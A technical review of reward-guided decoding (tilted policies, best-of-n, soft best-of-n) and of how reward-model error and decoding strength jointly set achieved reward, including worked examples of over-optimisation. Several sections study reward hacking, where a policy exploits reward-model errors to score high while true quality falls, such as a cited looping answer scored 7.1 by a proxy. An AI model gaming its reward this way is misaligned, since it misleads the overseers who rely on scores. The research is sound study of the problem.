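# Decoding Strength and Reward-Model Uncertainty: How Together They Determine Achieved Reward

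## Learned rewards, tilted decoding and best-of-n

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model as it answers, without retraining it. The language model produces candidate responses to a prompt, a reward model gives each one a numerical score for quality, and a selection rule called a decoder favours the candidates with high scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a model's answers to what people prefer, uses the same kind of reward model to change the language model's weights.

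The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before any reward is applied. It gives each possible response y a probability π_ref(y). The true reward r*(y) is how good the response actually is. The decoder has no access to r*(y), only to the reward model's estimate of it, the score r̂(y). The achieved reward is the average true reward of the responses the decoder returns.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

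Annotators often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so most reward models learn from these comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, and that preference is one data point.

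The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences. In practice, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole model on the comparisons.

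The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. That amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". This does no harm in decoding. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards differing only by a term that depends on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to responses). Developers often shift the scores to average zero.

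The size of the reward differences depends on an assumption about noise. One way to derive Bradley–Terry is to suppose that the annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever comes out higher. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write it this way in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, with the spread of the noise fixed in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a broader model reduces to Bradley–Terry when the logistic noise has a scale of exactly one, a value that is assumed rather than measured.

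With a noise level of T, the preference probability becomes σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/T), so doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap in reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this means that a pair annotators label correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. We therefore can't tell from 75% agreement whether the two responses were close in quality or the annotators were careless. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states more generally that multiplying the reward weights and the noise level by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. It removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one, which is one sensible choice of unit.

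Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. The choices of an annotator who never errs reveal only the order of the options, but if an annotator errs more often when two options are close in reward, the error rate also reveals how close they are. This works only if the noise has the assumed form and the data are unlimited, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that human judgements fit such assumptions perfectly.

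Annotators also differ from one another. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of Bradley–Terry that multiplies the reward gap by each annotator's reliability, so a careful annotator chooses as if the gap were larger. Plain Bradley–Terry has no reliability term and can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Fang and colleagues instead let the noise vary by response, and show that comparisons alone then can't determine either the rewards or the noise. They also ask whether each response clears two quality thresholds, which is enough to determine both. The researcher sets the thresholds, and the distance between them defines the unit of reward.

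### A posterior over rewards

Fitting by maximum likelihood returns a single reward function. Many others may explain the comparisons nearly as well, and they can disagree sharply about a response unlike any that the annotators saw. Bayesian inference keeps all of them, with weights. It starts from a prior distribution over reward functions, multiplies it by the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed comparisons D under each function, and rescales the result to sum to one:

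p(r | D) ∝ p(r) · ∏ σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This is the posterior over reward functions. *Preference Construction* (2025) applies the rule to individual people's preferences and gives a reason to use the posterior: a biased judgement may lower the weight of the true preference function but cannot rule that function out.

For each response, the posterior gives a distribution over possible rewards. Its mean is a natural best estimate, and its variance measures how much the plausible reward functions disagree about that response. A single fitted score doesn't capture this disagreement. For example, two responses can both score 2, one because it resembles thousands of labelled examples and the other because the network happened to extrapolate to that value.

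Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a neural network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, approximate it after ordinary training. They treat the fitted weights as the peak of the posterior and use the curvature around that peak to estimate how far the weights could move and still fit the data. They do this only for a small set of added weights, which keeps the computation manageable. Each response then gets a Gaussian distribution of reward centred on the ordinary score, so the method adds a variance without changing the mean. They intend the variance to grow as responses move away from the training data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead trains the network to output two numbers for each response, a utility and a confidence. Two forecasts that one answer beats another 75% of the time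 can then differ in how much evidence supports them, which plain Bradley–Terry cannot represent.

Posterior variance measures uncertainty about the reward function, so it shrinks with more data. Fang and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean how much annotators disagree. If half of all people prefer the short answer and half the long one, that disagreement will remain however much data is collected.

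A decoder chooses between responses, so it depends on the uncertainty in the gap between their rewards, which the separate variances don't fully determine. Suppose two responses have rewards with a variance of 1 each. If the errors are independent, the gap has a variance of 2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for two near-identical answers, the gap has a variance of only 0.2, so the order of the responses can be fairly certain even when their individual scores are not.

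### The tilted policy

Most decoders of this kind approximate one target distribution, the tilted policy. It reweights the reference model by the exponential of the score:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β · r̂(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(β · r̂(y)) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the decoding strength. At β = 0 the score has no effect, and as β grows the probability gathers on the highest-scoring response.

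The exponential looks arbitrary until one asks what it optimises. The answer involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If a decoder always returns the same response, and the reference model gives that response one time in twenty, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

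Now consider every possible policy π, and look for the one with the highest value of

expected score under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The tilted policy is the unique winner. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, state the result in this form, and Rafailov and colleagues give the proof, which is short. Taking logarithms in the definition of π_β and rearranging gives r̂(y) = (1/β) · [log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z]. Substitute this for the score in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

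(1/β) · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)].

The first term does not depend on π. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and π_β are the same distribution. So π_β is the best choice of π, and it attains the maximum value, (log Z)/β.

The KL term keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model had a chance to be accurate, and it preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress the second effect, because without the penalty the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring response or responses, even if the score is perfect.

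*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three responses, the best of which is rare. Tilting them at β = 1 gives response C a weight of 0.05 × e^0.820 = 0.114. The three weights add up to 1.111, so C has a probability of 0.102 after tilting.

| | A | B | C | Expected score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score r̂ | 0.016 | 0.164 | 0.820 | | |
| Probability at β = 0 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 |
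| Probability at β = 1 | 0.686 | 0.212 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.024 |
| Probability at β = 5 | 0.190 | 0.106 | 0.704 | 0.598 | 1.535 |

At β = 1 the decoder hardly differs from the reference model. At β = 5 response C, which the reference model returns one time in twenty, appears seven times in ten. The tilted policy's objective value at β = 5 is 0.598 − 1.535/5 = 0.291, compared with 0.820 − 2.996/5 = 0.221 for always returning C and 0.086 for the unchanged reference model.

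The same table shows why the scale of the scores matters. Multiplying all three scores by five and setting β to 1 gives exactly the probabilities in the bottom row, because the tilted policy depends only on the product β · r̂. The preference data fixed the size of r̂ only under an assumed noise level, so "β = 5" is hard to interpret without knowing which reward model it multiplies. A β copied from one reward model to another can be several times too large or too small.

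The notation can also be confusing. Rafailov and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, write β for the weight on the KL term. This weight is a temperature, the reciprocal of the strength used above.

Korbak and colleagues also call the tilted policy a "posterior", because it results from updating a prior, the reference model, on evidence, the exponentiated score. The algebra is sound, but this posterior is a distribution over responses, whereas the one in the previous section is a distribution over reward functions. Given unlimited well-chosen comparisons and an assumed noise level, the posterior over rewards would concentrate on one function, up to an additive constant. The tilted policy in the table would still spread its probability over A, B and C, because β sets its spread. The Bayesian reading doesn't supply a value for β either, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited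 guidance on such settings. From here on, "posterior" alone means the posterior over rewards.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Z is easy to compute for three responses, but for a real language model it is a sum over every text the model could write. Practical decoders therefore work from samples.

Best-of-n draws n responses independently from the reference model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n makes it stronger. In the example above, it returns C only 19% of the time with four draws, because C is usually not among them, and 92% of the time with fifty.

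Soft best-of-n draws the same n candidates but picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability proportional to exp(β · r̂(yᵢ)). At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, which amounts to sampling from the reference model. As β grows without limit, the method becomes best-of-n. If β stays fixed and n grows, its output approaches the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses λ for the temperature, 1/β, while Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use λ for its inverse, β. A λ of 0.1 therefore means a strength of 10 in the first paper and 0.1 in the second.

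### From score to achieved reward

A decoder optimises an estimate of the true reward, and Yang and colleagues show how far the two can differ. They trained a language model for too long against a small reward model. When asked about companies that give back to the community, the language model produced a loop of phrases about ensuring quality and compliance. The small reward model scored this answer at 7.1, while the larger model that stood in for the true reward scored it at −0.9.

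The general pattern is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues define it for decoders as the case where, past some threshold of strength, the expected score and the KL divergence continue to rise while the achieved reward falls. Aminian and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any case in which the score has some error. The narrower definition is more useful for setting a strength, since practically every learned score has some error.

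The reward a decoder achieves depends on both how accurate the reward model is and how strongly the decoder favors high-scoring outputs. Even a reliable measure of the model's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the achieved reward.

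## Why a more accurate reward estimate can achieve less reward

The covariance between true reward and score alone determines whether a slightly stronger decoder achieves more or less reward. Accuracy tests usually measure this covariance on the wrong set of responses.

### The slope of the achieved reward

Write E_β for an average over responses drawn from the tilted policy at strength β. The achieved reward is then

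E_β[r*] = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(β · r̂(y)) · r*(y) / Z(β).

Differentiating the numerator or Z with respect to β multiplies each term by r̂(y), so the quotient rule gives

dE_β[r*]/dβ = E_β[r* · r̂] − E_β[r*] · E_β[r̂] = Cov_β(r*, r̂).

The covariance is positive when higher-scoring responses tend to be better and negative when they tend to be worse. The subscript means that the average runs over the responses the decoder produces at strength β, which can be very different from the reference model's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the identity for any bounded property of a response. The paper studies how often a model endorses a user's false belief, and the same formula gives the rate at which that behaviour grows with β.

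Replacing r* with r̂ gives the slope of the expected score, Var_β(r̂). A variance is never negative, so the expected score rises with β however bad the reward model is. The KL divergence from the reference model also rises, with slope β · Var_β(r̂). Over-optimisation in Khalaf and colleagues' sense therefore begins exactly where Cov_β(r*, r̂) turns negative, which is also where the best strength lies. If the covariance stays positive, the achieved reward keeps growing with β, and the only reason to limit β is the KL divergence.

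Splitting the score into truth and error, r̂ = r* + e, shows how the covariance can change sign:

Cov_β(r*, r̂) = Var_β(r*) + Cov_β(r*, e).

The first term is what a perfect score would contribute. The second is negative when the reward model overrates the worse responses among those the decoder now returns. Over-optimisation occurs only when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, and both terms change with β.

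### What an ordinary accuracy test measures

A typical test of a reward estimate draws responses from the reference model and compares their estimated rewards with their true quality. The result may be a mean squared error, a correlation or the share of response pairs ranked correctly. All three measure accuracy on the reference model's responses, that is, at β = 0.

That is enough to judge whether a small increase in strength from zero helps. Shapira and colleagues show that if the covariance is positive on ordinary samples, some range of strengths above zero must improve on the reference model. Their theorem doesn't establish how wide that range is. They also point out that rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse the effect as β grows, because exponential weights give those responses increasing influence.

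*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) considers a generator that should follow a true reward but can only query substitute scores, which are easier to obtain. It compares the tilted policy built from the substitute with the ideal one built from the true reward. If both rewards are shifted to have the same average, then for small β the KL divergence between the two policies is (β²/2) times the mean squared error on ordinary samples, plus terms of order β³. When decoding is weak, halving the squared error therefore roughly halves the divergence from the ideal policy.

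*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives a formula that holds at any strength. It integrates the variance of the error over a series of distributions, each made by tilting the reference distribution by a mixture of the true and approximate rewards, from all true to all approximate. When β is above zero, an accuracy test on ordinary samples draws from none of these distributions. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, reach the same conclusion in an idealised model where the reward depends on one hidden direction in the input. Their bound on the reward lost by using a learned score multiplies the error on reward-weighted samples by the strength and by a factor for how well those samples cover the policies between the ideal and learned ones.

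One result looks like an exception. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, write the whole gain in reward as a covariance under the reference model:

E_β[r*] − E_0[r*] = Cov_0(r*, exp(β · r̂)/Z).

So anyone with enough reference samples, each labelled with its true reward, could predict the achieved reward at every strength without running the decoder. But high β requires many samples, because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to a few very rare responses. If the sample contains none of them, the estimate will look precise but be wrong.

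In an image-generation experiment, Sargood and colleagues compared a plain average of four substitute scores with a combination fitted to 32 true rewards for each prompt. The plain average was slightly closer to the ideal tilted policy, as estimated from unsteered samples (a divergence of 0.436 against 0.466). Yet the images it steered missed the target average reward by 2.73, against 1.27 for the fitted combination. They tuned the sampler's strength separately for each method, so these misses reflect both the score and the sampler's strength.

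### Same ranking, smaller scale

The numbers in this example and the next are new calculations from the formulas above, not published results.

Suppose the true reward of the reference model's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's raw score, s, is the true reward plus independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. A response with a raw score of 2 probably has a true reward below 2, because noise probably raised its score. Given both variances, the best estimate of a response's true reward is the posterior mean, s/2.

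By the usual measure, mean squared error, the posterior mean is clearly better than the raw score (0.5 versus 1). The two rank all responses in the same order.

With normal distributions, the covariance between the score and the true reward does not change with β, so the achieved reward is β times the covariance on ordinary samples, and the KL divergence is β²/2 times the variance of the score. The raw score has a covariance of 1 with the true reward and a variance of 2, so at β = 1 it achieves a reward of 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1.0 nats. The posterior mean is more accurate, but its covariance with the true reward and its variance are both 0.5, so at β = 1 it achieves half as much reward, 0.5, at 0.25 nats.

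The posterior mean achieves less reward here only because its scores are half as large, which halves the effective β and makes the decoder weaker. With β = 2 for the posterior mean, the two decoders are the same policy, with an achieved reward of 1.0 at 1.0 nats. Best-of-n gives the same policy with either set of scores because it uses only their order.

The posterior mean also does better on the objective that the tilted policy is meant to maximise, which at β = 1 is achieved reward minus KL divergence. The posterior mean gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while the raw score gets 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. More generally, among all policies that reweight responses by their score alone, tilting by the average true reward at each score gives the best trade-off between achieved reward and KL divergence. But if the goal is achieved reward alone, the posterior mean can tilt the policy too little at the nominal strength.

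The posterior mean's expected score also always equals the achieved reward. Both are 0.5 here, whereas the raw score has an expected value of 2.0 but an achieved reward of 1.0. The slope of the achieved reward is therefore Var_β(r̂), which cannot be negative. This means that a score equal to the average true reward of the responses receiving it cannot be over-optimised, although decoding too weakly can still leave some reward unachieved.

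An engineer who replaces a raw score with a better-calibrated one but keeps the old β also reduces the decoding strength, and may conclude that calibration lowers the achieved reward. Comparing the two scores at equal KL divergence avoids this mistake.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for policy-gradient training: even with a reward model that orders every response correctly, the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly if the model's scores barely differ. A much less accurate model with well-separated scores can raise it faster. The paper also finds that a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for best-of-n, as expected, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

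### Error in the wrong place

Rescaling can't fix every case. Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses have true rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% all have a true reward of −2. That 1% might be programs that look finished but do not run.

Model A scores the 99% exactly. On the bad 1%, its score is right on average but has a normal error of variance 4. Model B's score has a normal error of variance 1 on every response.

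On ordinary samples Model A is far ahead. Its mean squared error is 0.04 and its correlation with the true reward is about 0.98, while Model B has an error of 1.0 and a correlation of about 0.71. Model A orders more than 99% of random pairs correctly, and Model B about 75%. Sampling exactly from the tilted policy gives these results:

| β | A: achieved reward | A: KL (nats) | B: achieved reward | B: KL (nats) |
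|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.74 | 21.5 | 3.00 | 9.0 |

At β = 3 the nearly perfect model returns bad responses about 95% of the time.

The cause is the way an exponential treats errors. An error of +4 at β = 3 multiplies a response's weight by e¹², or about 160,000. An error of −4 can do no more than remove the weight that the response had. The two don't cancel, even though the errors average zero. For a normal error with variance s², the average of exp(β · e) is exp(β²s²/2), so the error adds

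β²s²/2

to the logarithm of a group's weight. This is equivalent to a bonus of βs²/2 on the true reward of every response in the group, and the bonus grows with the strength.

Under Model B every response gets the same bonus, which cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Model B therefore achieves exactly what the true reward would at the same β, although it moves about twice as far from the reference model in KL divergence. Under Model A only the bad responses get the bonus. At β = 3 the bonus adds 18 to their log-weight and their true reward of −2 subtracts 6. The good responses gain 4.5 from the genuine spread in their quality. After allowing for the groups' sizes, the bad responses outweigh the good by about 18 to 1.

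Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a gap between the policies for the true and learned rewards that grows exponentially with the size of the error and the decoding strength. Model A's gap follows this pattern. Model B has 25 times Model A's squared error but no gap, so the size of the error alone does not determine the gap.

Testing Model A only at low decoding strength would not have revealed the problem. At β = 1 it reduces the share of bad responses from 1% to 0.6%, because their low average score still dominates. Their share passes 1% again at β = 4/3. The achieved reward peaks just below β = 2, where the covariance reaches zero. At β = 2 Model A still ranks the good responses correctly among themselves, which contributes +0.93 to the covariance. But the bad responses that the decoder still produces now have an average score of 6, against 2 for the good ones, which contributes −1.03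 and makes the total slightly negative. By β = 2.6 the decoder does worse than the unsteered reference model.

Which model achieves more reward depends on how far the decoder moves. At half a nat, Model A achieves 0.98 and Model B about 0.7, so Model A is better for gentle steering. At 9 nats, Model B achieves 3.0 and Model A less than 0.5. Unlike in the previous example, the difference between the models isn't one of scale.

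These figures assume exact sampling from the tilted policy, and at β = 3 that is a strong assumption. The bad responses that take over under Model A have scores around 10, which is six standard deviations above their group's average. The reference model produces a response with such a score about once in a hundred billion draws. No practical sampler would find one. Best-of-n shows what a realistic number of candidates does, here by numerical integration:

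| Candidates N | A: achieved reward | B: achieved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.4 | 3.4 |

With a thousand candidates, Model A is comfortably better, and a bad response gets the top score only about 5% of the time. With a million, Model A is far worse than picking at random. Someone who chose Model A for its accuracy would be right for most candidate counts in use today, but couldn't tell from the accuracy figure at what count the choice becomes wrong.

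Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both points in *Whether or Where?*. If errors are normal but their variance depends on the true reward, then as N grows, the true reward achieved by best-of-n approaches the level where the variance is largest. When that level is below average, a large enough N does worse than random choice. They also show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N reaches about 1/δ. In four of six simulated settings where the error was largest for the worst responses, the achieved reward had started to fall by N = 512. In one of these four, the reward model still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

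The exact numbers depend on the errors being normally distributed. Errors with heavier tails can lower the achieved reward even when their spread is the same for every response. If Model A's errors had instead been most spread out on the best responses, the same bonus would have raised the achieved reward.

### A correct reward used too softly

A decoder can also fall short of the highest possible reward when its reward estimate has no error. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses to a political question. The reference model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2.

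Tilting by the user's true values at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by e, or 2.7. This raises its probability from 10% to only 23%, for an achieved reward of 1.23. Tilting by exaggerated values of 0 and 3 instead raises the probability to 69% and the achieved reward to 1.69, even though these values do not accurately reflect what the user wants.

A reward gap of 3 at β = 1 gives the same policy as the true gap of 1 at β = 3, so exaggerating the gap has the same effect as strengthening the decoder. The drawback is that the KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 1.0 nats. With perfect knowledge of the reward, the result at β = 1 was modest only because the reference model rarely gives the preferred answer and the decoder was too weak to overcome this.

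Wang and colleagues build on this observation by treating reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes its best reply. The leader chooses a reward function, and the follower, the language model, responds with the tilted policy for that reward. The leader aims to maximize achieved reward and may give the model a reward function that differs from the user's true values. Without a limit, the leader would assign the best response an infinite reward, so Wang and colleagues require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B.

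To find the best reward, consider changing the reward given to a single response y. The achieved reward then changes at the rate

β · π(y) · (r*(y) − E_π[r*]),

where π is the current tilted policy. The sign depends only on whether y is better or worse than what the decoder achieves on average. It pays to raise the reward of every better-than-average response until it hits B, and to lower every other to 0. The optimal reward is therefore a threshold: B above some level m, 0 below it. The level m has to equal the achieved reward that the threshold itself produces. In the two-response case with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, which does lie between the two true values.

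m is easy to find by repeatedly halving an interval. At each trial threshold, one takes a few responses drawn from the reference model, weights those above the threshold by exp(β · B), and checks whether the weighted average of their true values lies above or below the threshold. The comparison shows which half of the interval contains m. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use ten samples per prompt and replace the hard step with a smooth S-shaped curve, because the step makes the reward jump when a score changes slightly.

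The threshold reward boosts other good responses as well as the top one. In a five-response example with B = 2, the smooth version achieves a reward of 1.39. Giving the full reward only to the best response achieves 1.06, because that response is too rare for the boost to matter and the other good responses get no boost.

The bound B also limits how far the policy can move. Wang and colleagues prove that if no reward exceeds B, the KL divergence is at most β · T · B for a decoder that works token by token on responses of up to T tokens. This guarantee is loose, since it allows 1,536 nats with β = 1, B = 12 and T = 128. It is still useful because it shows that the limit depends on the product of β and B, so a larger B calls for a smaller β.

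"Optimal" here means optimal under that bound on the reward's size, with β fixed. If the limit were on KL divergence instead, and the score were exactly the user's value, no reshaping could beat the plain tilted policy with a suitable β, because that policy already gives the highest expected reward at its KL divergence. The case for reshaping is strongest when β is hard to raise, or when the reward model makes errors at high scores whose effect a bound can limit. Wang and colleagues add that their threshold adapts to each prompt, unlike a single global β.

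They tested the method on two token-by-token decoders. ARGS applies the reward model to each candidate next token, and controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the reward of the finished response. For each setting, they chose the strength that worked best for the unshaped decoder without visible over-optimisation, and used the same strength with the shaped reward. The shaped reward produced a higher average score in all six comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.32. The largest gain was from 2.97 to 3.29, in a setting where the unsteered model scored 1.62. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses as good as or better than the unshaped ones 67% of the time on average. That figure counts ties in favour of the shaped method, so 50% would not mean the two methods were equal.

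The average scores come from the same reward model that guided the decoder, so a higher score could also reflect over-optimisation. A test that used one reward model to guide decoding and another to judge the result gives stronger evidence. The shaped reward still scored higher in all three pairings, though in one the gain was only 0.06. Another test added random noise to the guiding score and found almost no loss. The result fell from 3.33 to 3.31 in one setting and stayed at 3.40 in the other. This noise had the same variance for every response, like Model B's, so the test does not cover errors concentrated on bad responses.

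The same experiments show that the range between too soft and too sharp can be narrow. When Wang and colleagues raised the strength of unbounded ARGS from 0.5 to 2, the average score rose, but the share of its answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. Limiting each token's reward to 2 prevented the reversal. But a limit alone did not always help. Capping the reward in controlled decoding lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96 because it erased the differences between good and very good responses.

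### What would predict the outcome

Even when a posterior over rewards has an accurate mean and variances that are sensible on average, predicting the achieved reward also requires knowing how the reference model's responses are distributed in true quality. The political example depended on a preferred answer that appears one time in ten, and no improvement to the reward model would have changed that. The prediction also requires the size of the score differences as well as their order, because the differences set the real strength of any given β.

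The hardest thing to learn is how the errors relate to true quality among the responses that the decoder reaches. Models A and B differ in this relationship, but an average over ordinary responses hides the difference. A posterior might have high variance on the bad 1%, but how the decoder should use that information is a separate decision. A prediction of achieved reward should also account for the sampling method, because a bad response that appears once in a hundred billion draws can dominate the exact tilted policy but almost certainly won't appear among a decoder's thousand candidates.

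For exact tilting, the gain over the reference model is the area under the curve of Cov_b(r*, r̂) from b = 0 to b = β, where b is the tilting strength. An ordinary accuracy test supplies only the information needed to find the covariance at b = 0.

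## Choosing a decoder and measuring how sharp it is

A fair comparison between decoders holds their strength equal, but their settings have different units. Best-of-n uses a number of candidates, soft best-of-n uses a number of candidates and a β, and other samplers use a rate or a number of steps. The KL divergence from the reference model measures the strength of all of them on one scale.

### Best-of-n

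Rank every possible response by score and give each a percentile between 0 and 1. The percentile u of a single draw from the reference model is then uniformly distributed, and the highest of N independent draws has density N · u^(N−1). Under that density log u averages −1/N, so the KL divergence from the reference model is

log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The scores enter this calculation only through their ranking, so N alone sets the strength.

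Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation ignores repeated draws. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability and the reward model scores one higher. However large N is, the decoder can at most return the higher-scoring answer every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.93 nats at N = 1,024.

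The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. It is therefore nearly exact when N²δ is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, unlike yes-or-no answers. When a response contains long reasoning followed by a short answer, the formula can be accurate for the whole response but greatly overstate the divergence for the final answer alone.

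When repeats are likely, using the reference probability ε of the returned response gives a better figure. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of log[(1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε] over returned responses is also an upper bound. Once N draws are almost certain to include the response, this expression is close to log(1/ε) and stops growing with N. When repeats are rare, the bound is almost 1 nat too high, so they also propose a tighter estimator. They conjecture that the average of this estimator is an upper bound too, and tens of thousands of random tests support the conjecture, but they have no proof.

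The next table lists the formula's values and the β corresponding to each N. The last two columns are new calculations for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.

| N | Best-of-n: KL bound (nats) | β of the tilted policy with the same average score | KL of that tilted policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.75 |
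| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 5.28 |

If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, the values of β are one fifth as large and the other columns stay the same. As expected, the tilted policy reaches the same average score at a lower divergence.

Strength grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. Once N is large, doubling it adds about 0.7 nats, and reaching 9 nats takes roughly 22,000 candidates.

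### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n separates the decoding strength, β, from the number of candidates, N. It reduces to the reference model at β = 0 and to best-of-n at very large β. Between these limits, β sets the target tilted policy, and N determines how closely the decoder approximates it.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining distance. If π_N,β is the decoder's actual output distribution, then

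KL(π_β ‖ π_N,β) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(β · r̂) divided by its mean, both taken over the reference model's responses. For large N the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the earlier example with three responses, CV² is about 9 at β = 5, so the bound is 0.64 nats with 10 candidates, 0.086 with 100 and 0.009 with 1,000.

The paper also argues that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general, but a small case suggests that it can. With two equally likely responses and a β at which the tilted policy returns the better one 75% of the time, soft best-of-n returns it 69.4% of the time with four candidates and 72.4% with eight. Doubling N cuts the divergence from 0.0077 to 0.0017 nats, a drop of more than three quarters, whereas a 1/N rate would only halve it. So it is safer to treat 1/N as a guaranteed rate than as the actual one.

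For scores between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees that a decoder with N candidates is within ε nats of the tilted policy if β ≤ log(1 + 4Nε). With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, β can be at most 2.0 with 16 candidates, 3.3 with 64 and 6.0 with 1,024. If the scores span ten points, these limits are ten times smaller. The rule covers the worst case, so a particular reward model may allow a higher β.

Beyond some point, raising β changes soft best-of-n very little, because it can return only a candidate from its pool. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that its divergence from the reference model never exceeds that of the exact tilted policy, or log N. With normal scores of standard deviation 1, the tilted policy at β = 10 has a divergence of 50 nats. Soft best-of-n with 16 candidates cannot exceed 2.8 nats at any β,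 so it cannot produce that policy. At β = 10 it is practically best-of-16, and reporting only its β would overstate how sharp it is.

The strength it does deliver is easy to estimate. Let wᵢ be the probability of picking candidate i from a given pool. Phan and colleagues compute

D = Σ wᵢ · log(N · wᵢ)

for each pool and average it over many pools. If all the candidates have equal weight, D is zero. With four candidates and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.45 nats. The calculation needs only scores that the decoder has already produced, and the average of D is never below the decoder's true divergence. It also exceeds the exact tilted policy's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15.

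D overestimates the true divergence when β is very large. If one candidate takes all the weight, D equals log N, while the true divergence of best-of-n is almost 1 nat lower. For these cases, Phan and colleagues give a matching lower estimate. They place a returned response in fresh pools, each with N − 1 other draws, and average its chance of selection. Multiplying that average by N estimates how much more often the decoder returns the response than the reference model does. The average logarithm of this ratio across returned responses approaches the true divergence as the number of pools and responses grows.

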